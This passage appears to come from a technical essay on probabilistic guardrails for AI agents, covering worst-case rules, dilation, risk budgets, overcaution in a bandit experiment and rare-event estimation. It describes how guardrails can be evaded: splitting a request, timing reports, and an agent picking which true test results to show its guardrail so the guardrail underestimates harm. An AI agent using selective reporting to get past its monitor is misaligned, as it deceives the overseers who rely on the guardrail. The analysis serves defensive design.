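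Another way is for the agent to refuse A with a plan to accept B. Elga objects that B has the same payoffs whether the agent refused A or never heard of it. An agent that cares only about money has no reason to treat the two cases differently, and he thinks a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. This objection seems weaker against a guardrail, because the guardrail's designers care about the result of the whole sequence. That gives them a reason to build in a plan even if no single step does.

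Other philosophers have defended ranges of probability against this argument. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Bradley and Steele argue that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong and that an agent without exact probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler also finds, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, that Elga has not proved his case.

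A guardrail faces a similar problem with two changes that are safe only when made together, such as updating a database and the program that reads it. If the guardrail assesses each change as though the other would never happen, it blocks both. Nobody gains money from this, but an adversary who wants to stop the work could do so by splitting a safe request into two.

### A sure loss in two steps

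The bundle inequality protects an agent only while its set of theories stays the same. New information can remove the protection by widening a range of probabilities, which is called dilation. In the status light example, dilation made the guardrail block an action whatever the light showed. In 1993, Seidenfeld and the statistician Larry Wasserman studied which sets of probabilities are prone to dilation. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) note in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that dilation conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a final decision.

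Take a fair coin and an unrelated event F, whose probability q could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone tosses the coin out of sight and tells the agent only whether it "matches" F. It matches if it landed heads and F is true, or if it landed tails and F is false. The probability of a match is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - q) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

under every theory. If there is a match, the coin landed heads exactly when F is true, so

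$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{q/2}{1/2} = q, \qquad P(\text{heads} \mid \text{no match}) = 1 - q$$

Before the report, the probability of heads was exactly 1/2. After either report, it could be anything from 0 to 1.

A trader can exploit an agent that follows the worst-case rule and does not look ahead. The trader first offers the agent a ticket that pays 1 if the coin landed heads, at a price of 0.49. The ticket is worth 0.50 under every theory, so the agent buys it. The trader then tells the agent whether the coin matches F. Either way, the ticket's worst-case value falls to zero, so the agent sells it back for 0.01, a certain loss of 0.48. The trader needs to know the agent's rule and control when the report arrives, but does not need to know q in advance or choose the report's content.

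An agent with a single value for q could not lose this way. Its estimates after the two reports, q and 1 − q, average 1/2, so they cannot both be below 0.01. The worst-case agent uses q = 0 after a match and q = 1 after a mismatch, although no single theory supports both sales.

### Looking ahead and keeping what one has

Consistent planning prevents the loss because the agent foresees that it would sell the ticket for 0.01 and so refuses to buy it. But the agent also gives up good trades, since it would refuse the ticket even at a price of 0.10. If it could commit to keeping the ticket until the coin is revealed, it could buy the ticket at 0.49, and its worst-case gain would be 0.01.

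Another solution is for the agent to evaluate the trade itself instead of its total holdings. The agent that sold its ticket compared the worst case of its total holdings with and without the sale. Selling brings in 0.01 and gives up a ticket worth 1 under some theory, so the worst-case value of the sale is −0.99. If the agent had evaluated the sale this way, it would have kept the ticket.

An agent that accepts only trades with a worst-case value of at least zero cannot suffer a sure loss, even over a sequence of trades. The proof uses any one theory from the agent's original set. Each trade the agent accepts has an average value of at least zero under that theory, given what the agent knows at the time. By the law of total probability, so does the whole sequence, whereas a sure loss would have a negative average. The proof requires the agent to keep that theory unless the evidence makes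 it impossible. A guardrail that uses α to drop theories with low posteriors may not meet this condition.

The same change makes the agent worse at Elga's bets, as the table shows.

| How the agent decides | Elga's bets, one after the other | The coin ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Single probability for each event | Takes at least one | Buys it, and would sell it for 0.01 after at most one of the two reports |
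| Worst case of total holdings, without looking ahead | Refuses both | Buys it, then sells it and loses 0.48 |
| Worst case of total holdings, looking ahead | Takes both and gains 5 | Refuses to buy it |
| Worst case of each trade separately | Refuses both | Buys it and keeps it |

The agent in the third row takes both of Elga's bets because it knows that, once it holds A, adding B will turn a worst case of −5 into a certain 5. It needs no commitment to do this. The agent in the fourth row refuses B even if it already holds A, because it ignores how the bets offset each other. Whether an agent using the worst-case rule loses money or passes up Elga's certain gain therefore depends on whether it looks ahead and on what it compares.

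### What an adversary can do to a guardrail

A guardrail doesn't buy or sell anything, so a trader cannot drain it of money. The closest equivalent to selling the ticket at a loss is allowing the first half of a plan and blocking the second. This matters if stopping halfway is dangerous.

Suppose an agent replacing a pump has shut down the old one and is about to start the new one. Starting the new pump has a 3% probability of causing harm, C is 4%, and leaving both pumps off has a 10% probability of causing harm. The new pump has a status light with the same uncertain wiring as before. Without the light, the agent finishes the job at a risk of 3%. If the guardrail receives the light's reading, it blocks the new pump whatever the reading is, and the risk rises to 10%. An adversary could therefore raise the risk just by making sure the guardrail receives the reading. Designers could prevent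 this by requiring a safe stopping point before the guardrail allows the first step.

An adversary might also try to use information to get a dangerous action approved. Dilation doesn't help with this, since it never lowers the highest estimate. More generally, no honest report can be certain to lower a worst-case guardrail's estimate. Suppose the highest harm probability before the report is 0.20. Under the theory that gives this figure, the probabilities after the possible reports average 0.20, so at least one of them is 0.20 or more. If the theory is still in the guardrail's set after that report, the guardrail's highest estimate is also at least 0.20.

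This protection fails if the guardrail uses a wrong model of how someone chose the report. In an old puzzle that Halpern discusses, a fair lottery has picked one of three prisoners, a, b and c, for a pardon, and the other two will be executed. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the others who will be executed, and the jailer truthfully names b. Prisoner a reasons that the pardon must be his or c's, so his risk of execution has fallen from 2/3 to 1/2. But he would have reasoned the same way if the jailer had named c, so his estimate was bound to fall.

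His mistake is to ignore how the jailer chooses a name when both b and c will be executed. Let s be the probability that the jailer names b in that case. After hearing "b", prisoner a has a chance of being pardoned of

$$\frac{s}{1 + s}$$

If s is 1/2, prisoner a's chance of survival is still 1/3, so he learns nothing about his own fate from the jailer's answer. If s is unknown, his chance of survival could be anything from 0 to 1/2, so his worst-case risk of execution rises to 1. The same is true if the jailer names c.

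An AI agent that decides which test results to show its guardrail is in the jailer's position. Every result it shows may be true, but a guardrail that treats the selection as random could lower its estimate of harm each time. Both averaging and worst-case rules have this weakness if they leave out the correct theory of how the agent selects results. A worst-case guardrail that includes every way the agent might select them avoids the error, but it may then block the action whatever the agent reports.

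### Inconsistency in people and in models

*Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, by Caferra, Hey and colleagues, reports an experiment on whether people who face ambiguity keep to their plans. The participants were economics students at the University of Bari. In each of 35 problems, a student divided 40 units of money between Left and Right. The computer chose one side, and the student divided the money on that side between Left and Right again. The computer's second choice determined the payoff.

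The students did not know the probabilities. They had to judge by eye the proportions of two colours in an "Ambiguity Box", where coloured squares constantly changed places. One group of 58 was told that each student would be paid for one randomly chosen problem, at half a euro per unit. Another 58 made the same choices without payment.

Caferra and colleagues fitted four models to each student's choices and picked the one that fit best. In the first three, a myopic student treats each stage as the last, a resolute student keeps to a plan, and a sophisticated student plans around their later choices. All three score each option by a weighted mix of its worst and best cases. The fourth model, expected utility, uses a single set of probabilities and is always consistent.

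| Best-fitting model | Paid students | Unpaid students |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 3 (5.2%) | 5 (8.6%) |
| Resolute | 21 (36.2%) | 14 (24.1%) |
| Sophisticated | 1 (1.7%) | 0 |
| Expected utility | 33 (56.9%) | 39 (67.2%) |

Few students fit the model in which people can reverse their plans. Caferra and colleagues find this reassuring for economists who assume people are consistent, and suggest that payment made the students attend more to ambiguity. They report a significant shift from expected utility towards resolute choice. But a simple comparison of resolute students, 21 of 58 against 14 of 58, gives a p-value of about 0.16, so chance could explain the difference.

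The study is also weak evidence about reversals. The students were never asked for a plan, so their consistency was inferred from how well the models fitted. The fitted models contain very little ambiguity. No student's range extended more than 5% either side of the true probability, so a probability of 0.40 would range only from 0.38 to 0.42. For most students, the sophisticated and expected utility models fitted almost equally well, and the penalty for extra parameters favoured expected utility. Some of the 72 students assigned to expected utility may therefore have been planning around ambiguity.

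Even a much stronger result would have little bearing on guardrails. A survey of students can show how often people choose in each way, but a guardrail follows the rule its designers gave it, and they can calculate whether that rule loses money on the coin ticket. The large resolute group does suggest that keeping to a plan is not unusual.

Designers can also measure inconsistency in a model directly. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) calls a model coherent if its current prediction equals its expected prediction after an update. Exact Bayesian updating guarantees this, but most machine-learning models update only approximately. The paper's test draws a possible observation from the model's own predictions, so it needs no real-world data. It then updates the model on that observation and records the new prediction. After many repetitions,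 it compares the average new prediction with the current one.

The gap between the two limits how much a trader can extract. Let D be the total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no event such as harm is the difference between the two probabilities. When the trader cannot make the model lose more than it has, the largest sure loss is

$$\frac{D}{1 + D}$$

of its initial wealth. If a model puts the probability of harm at 3% now but expects an average of 5% after the update, D is 0.02 and the largest sure loss is about 2%. A guardrail with a single estimate is therefore safe from Dutch books only if it updates coherently, and the trained predictor in the 2026 design may not do so exactly.

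Incoherence changed decisions in the experiments by Reason and colleagues. They compared formulas for choosing which data to collect next. These formulas always agree for a coherent model, but they often chose different data for every approximate model studied. How much these disagreements worsened the results depended mainly on how accurate the model's predictions were. A perfectly coherent model can also be wrong, so a guardrail that passes the test may still underestimate harm.

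## How much useful work each rule blocks

A guardrail that blocked every action would never approve a harmful plan, but nobody would use it, so the rules also need comparing on how much harmless work they block. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as the first open problem for the 2024 rule. A simple theory may fit any amount of data and still class harmless actions as harmful, and there is no proven limit on how much this would hamper an agent. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help. Their "exploding bandit" experiment shows how the rule comes to block harmless work.

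### The exploding bandit

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and learns about their rewards by pulling them. This bandit has ten arms, each with a random selection from ten possible features. The agent can see which features each arm has, but doesn't know which features are valuable. An arm's average reward is the number of valuable features it has, and each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each possible set of valuable features is one theory, so there are 1,024 theories, all equally plausible at the start.

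An episode lasts at most 25 pulls, but it ends early if a reward exceeds a limit, which makes the bandit explode. Bengio and colleagues set the limit at the best arm's average reward in a typical episode, about 4.1. The arms with the highest rewards are therefore also the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety.

| Arm's average reward | Chance of explosion per pull | Chance of explosion over 25 pulls |
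|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 35% |
| 3 | 13% | 97% |
| 4 | 45% | almost 100% |

With C at 0.1, a guardrail given the true theory allows arms with an average reward of up to 2. With C at 0.01, the limit is 1. The stricter setting cuts the risk over 25 pulls from as much as 35% to about 2%, but it also halves the highest average reward available per pull.

Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes with four guardrails and several values of C. One guardrail used the true theory, one averaged over all theories, and one used the credible set. The fourth used the simpler rule meant for independent observations, although the observations in this experiment are not independent.

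| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True theory | Almost none at small C, many at C = 0.1 | Generally higher than with averaging at larger C |
| Average over theories | None at small C, many at larger C | Generally lower than with the true theory at larger C |
| Credible set, α near 1 | Many, because it rarely blocks | Rises with the extra risk, then starts to fall at C = 0.1 |
| Credible set, middling α | Similar to averaging | Similar to averaging |
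| Credible set, α near 0 | Few, even at larger C | Low, because it blocks almost everything |
| Rule for independent observations | Few | Low |

The settings explain why a small α blocks so much. The theorem requires α to be below δ/1,024, and at any such value all 1,024 theories are in the credible set at the first pull. Under the worst theory for an arm, all its features are valuable, so with C at 0.1 the guardrail allows only arms with at most two features. In about 57% of episodes none of the ten arms qualifies, and the episode ends before the first pull. An averaging rule allows arms with up to four features at the first pull, and at least one arm qualifies in 99% of episodes. Evidence that an arm is safe can come only from pulls, and the credible-set guardrail forbids most of them.

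A large α has the opposite fault. In a separate test, an agent pulled arms at random for 10,000 episodes, with no blocking and no explosions. The researchers compared the guardrail's estimates with the true probabilities. At large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of arms with a true explosion probability of 0.5. Its estimates were too high more often than the theorem guarantees overall, but the overestimates came from less dangerous arms, where they matter less.

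### What a bandit leaves out

Pulling an arm doesn't change any of the arms, so no pull sets up a later one, and the agent has no plan that a guardrail could allow and then interrupt. Ending an episode early loses reward but does no damage, and the guardrails check only the immediate harm of the next pull. The experiment therefore measures how much reward is lost to caution about single actions. It can't show whether a limit on the whole plan would block more or less.

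Bengio and colleagues did not test a budget, but their settings can be used for a rough comparison. Suppose an agent has two arms with average rewards of 1 and 2, and its guardrail uses the true theory. With a budget of 0.10, the agent could pull the better arm four times and the other 21 times, for an expected reward of about 29 and an explosion risk of about 9%. A per-action threshold of 0.1 would raise the expected reward to about 41 and the risk to 35%, while a threshold of 0.01 would lower them to about 25 and 2%. The budget falls between the two because the agent can limit how often it pulls the riskier arm.

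### What budgets release in practice

Chen measures usefulness as the share of an agent's authority that a budget releases, giving more weight to more consequential actions. In one of the four settings, a simulation of customer refunds, losses include legitimate refunds that the guardrail refuses, because otherwise a guardrail that blocked everything would look best.

| Budget | Authority released | Average loss |
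|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | $13 |
| 200 | 40% | $42 |
| 400 | 63% | $52 |
| 700 | 77% | $147 |
| 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

A fixed cap on single actions released 75% of the authority with a loss of $287. A budget of 700 released slightly more and lost about half as much. This favours the budget, but the simulation has only five scripted scenarios, and Chen chose how to price the losses.

Chen's database setting has much less middle ground. With budgets up to 6,250, the agents could not carry out any destructive action. At 6,500, they carried out at least one in 53% of the recorded tasks. At 8,000, the budget released at most 55% of the authority, but the average loss was $948, compared with about $1,075 without a guardrail. If one kind of action carries most of the risk, a budget is either too small for that action or large enough to let most of the harm through.

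The counts that Du and colleagues use in RATION block very little useful work. On AgentDyn, agents without a defence completed 68.3% of tasks when nobody attacked them, and agents with RATION completed 63.3%. The margins of error are about 12 percentage points, so this difference could be chance. Two of the 13 rival defences, CaMeL and Tool Filter, completed none of these tasks. But RATION's limits based on similar tasks block little work partly because an agent that reaches them can still continue. Raising these limits from the 80th percentile of past tasks to the maximum made no clear difference to safety or usefulness.

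### Estimating a risk of one in 100,000

A designer who wants a total risk of 1% over 1,000 equal steps can allow each step a harm probability of 0.00001. Testing can hardly confirm a probability this low, because a developer would need about 300,000 trials without any harm to show with 95% confidence that one kind of action is this safe.

Recent work on language models faces the same difficulty. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) finds that for some queries a harmful answer appears only after 10,000 samples or more, so a test that samples each query once will usually miss it. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) uses 1,048,576 direct samples to get a reference value of 0.0000124 for how often a model writes a toxic story, which corresponds to 13 toxic stories. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about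 0.000007 to 0.000021, so even after a million samples the developer could not tell whether this model was within an allowance of 0.00001.

Statisticians have methods for estimating the probability of rare events that need fewer samples. In importance sampling, which the tail-risk paper uses, researchers steer the model so that it produces harmful answers more often, then correct for the steering. If the steered model produces a particular answer 1,000 times as often as before, they count each occurrence as a thousandth of one. The estimate will be too low if the steered model misses some of the ways in which the original could do harm.

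Another method divides the rare event into less rare stages. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies this to probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Five stages with a probability of 0.1 each give an overall probability of 10⁻⁵, and a few thousand samples are enough to estimate each stage. But errors multiply across stages, so if every stage's estimate is 20% too low, the final estimate is about a third of the true value. The paper also proposes new scoring rules for comparing such estimates, because common measures of error stay very small when one tiny probability is mistaken for another.

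To choose the stages, researchers need a score for how close the model is to the rare event. The ideal score would be the probability that the event eventually happens, but *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that computing this probability would already solve the original problem. Training a model to predict it is also hard, because an event with a probability of 0.00001 gives about one positive example in 100,000 ordinary runs.

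These methods are progress, but they estimate how often a model produces a certain output for a given input. A guardrail needs the probability that an action causes harm in the world, which also depends on things the model doesn't control. It also needs a new estimate before every step. In the weighted-ensemble paper, each method gets 14,336 samples for its toxic-story estimate, far too many for an agent that is waiting to act.

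With an allowance of 0.00001 per step, even a rule that averages over theories can block an action because of a theory that is almost certainly false. Suppose a theory has a posterior probability of 1 in 2,000 and gives the action a harm probability of 0.1. It adds 0.00005 to the average, five times the allowance.

The charges in a budget also need statistical evidence. Chen divides the permitted failure rate equally among the steps. If the total is 5% over 1,000 steps, each charge can have at most a 0.00005 probability of being too low. The simplest form of conformal prediction needs about 20,000 past cases to set a margin at that level.

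A limit on log-odds instead requires the guardrail to estimate small probabilities with low relative error. At α = 0.5, it must distinguish 0.00001 from 0.0000165, a smaller gap than the uncertainty left by the million samples. Bengio and colleagues clip extreme probabilities in their 2026 definition of total risk. If they clipped at 0.0001, a rise from 0.000001 to 0.00009 would not count as a rise.

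Designers can avoid many of these estimates by restricting what an agent can do. An agent with read-only access to a database cannot delete its records, so designers don't need to run 300,000 trials to estimate that risk. This leaves more of the testing budget for the few steps whose risk is large enough to measure.

### When the budget runs out

A fixed budget limits the amount of risky work an agent can do, however useful that work is. Suppose a hospital's agent restarts servers, and each restart carries a risk of 0.0001. A budget of 0.01 allows 100 restarts, and then the agent must stop, even if every restart went well. Refilling the budget every month lets the agent continue, but also lets the total risk grow without limit.

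A designer could cap the total by making each refill smaller. If the monthly allowance starts at 0.05 and halves each month, the total never exceeds 0.10. But the tenth allowance is only about 0.0001, enough for a single restart. Any schedule that continues forever within a fixed total has the same problem, because its allowances must shrink towards zero.

Chen's guardrail doesn't refund a charge when no harm follows. In the live test, it deducted about 6,400 units for deleting a table, although the loss was $1,350, and recorded the difference for use in setting later charges. Refunds would defeat the budget, because an agent could take a 1% risk, get the charge back and repeat this 100 times, for a total risk of 63%.

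Evidence that an alarming theory was wrong is a better reason to free part of the budget. A guardrail that keeps a separate total for each theory frees that part automatically, because it ignores a theory's total once the theory leaves the credible set.

A hostile user can sabotage a shared budget. If all of a company's users draw on one budget of 0.10, eleven actions with a charge of 0.009 each leave almost nothing for anyone else. The actions need not be dangerous, and worst-case charges make the attack easier because the user can choose actions that look harmful under one unlikely theory. Separate budgets prevent this, but then the total risk grows with the number of users, and one person may open several accounts. As a compromise, the company can cap each user at 0.01 within the shared total. A per-action threshold avoids the problem, since one user's actions don't use up anyone else's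 allowance.

Under Chen's contract, an agent that has exhausted its budget can still read data, and it can replace an action that would exceed the budget with a safe default, such as a draft refund for a person to approve. This shifts some of the work to the people who review the drafts. In the live test with a low budget, the models sent a human operator an average of 1.8 to 3 requests per run on the task that involved deleting a table.

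### Stopping halfway

The argument that a budget limits total harm assumes that stopping does no harm. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 guardrail relies on a similar condition, that nothing happens by default when it withholds a prediction.

If stopping can do harm, the budget's limit becomes

$$P(\text{harm}) \le \delta + B + P(\text{stop partway}) \times s$$

where s is the highest probability of harm from an unfinished task. Suppose B is 0.01, the guardrail stops one task in five partway, and an unfinished task causes harm in 10% of cases. Stopping then adds 0.02, twice the whole budget.

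A fixed threshold can even block the safer of two options, as when the guardrail left both pumps off. A guardrail that compares acting with not acting could avoid this, as long as its forecast includes the harm from unfinished work.

Designers can reduce the problem by reserving the whole charge for a task before it starts. Chen does this for refunds. Ten $50 coupons carry the same total charge as one $500 refund, which is 675 units. With a budget of 500 units, charging for each coupon as it came would allow seven and block the other three. Chen's guardrail calculates the charge for all ten first and blocks them all. This check is meant to stop people from splitting a large refund, but it would also prevent half-finished work.

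For longer tasks, a guardrail could require enough budget for the next step and for a safe retreat after it, much as an aircraft carries fuel to reach another airport. But this reserve is unavailable for other work, and some tasks have no safe retreat.

### One plan under each rule

Suppose an agent has to install an update on 100 machines, 50 old and 50 new. The update is incompatible with one of the two types, equally likely to be either. Each installation on an incompatible machine has a 0.002 chance of destroying important data. Nobody would discover the damage until a later audit, so the agent learns nothing during the installations. It updates the old machines first.

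The per-action threshold is 0.01, and the plan-level limit and the budget are both 0.05. The average charge per installation is 0.001 and the worst-case charge is 0.002.

| Rule | Installations allowed | Harm if the old machines are incompatible | Harm if the new machines are incompatible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action limit | 100 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Plan-level limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Budget, average charge | 50 | 9.5% | 0 |
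| Budget, worst-case charge | 25 | 4.9% | 0 |

The average-charge budget keeps the expected risk just under 5%, but if the old machines are the incompatible ones, the risk is nearly twice that. The worst-case budget stays within 5% under both theories but allows half as many installations. A guardrail that keeps a separate total for each theory could allow 50 installations, 25 on each type of machine, with a risk of 4.9% under either theory. The agent would have to change its order of work to use this allowance. A plan for the same 50 machines would also pass the plan-level limit.

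These figures assume that a partly updated network is safe. If it had a 3% chance of causing harm by itself, the worst-case budget's risk would rise to about 7.7% when the old machines are incompatible, above the 5% limit.
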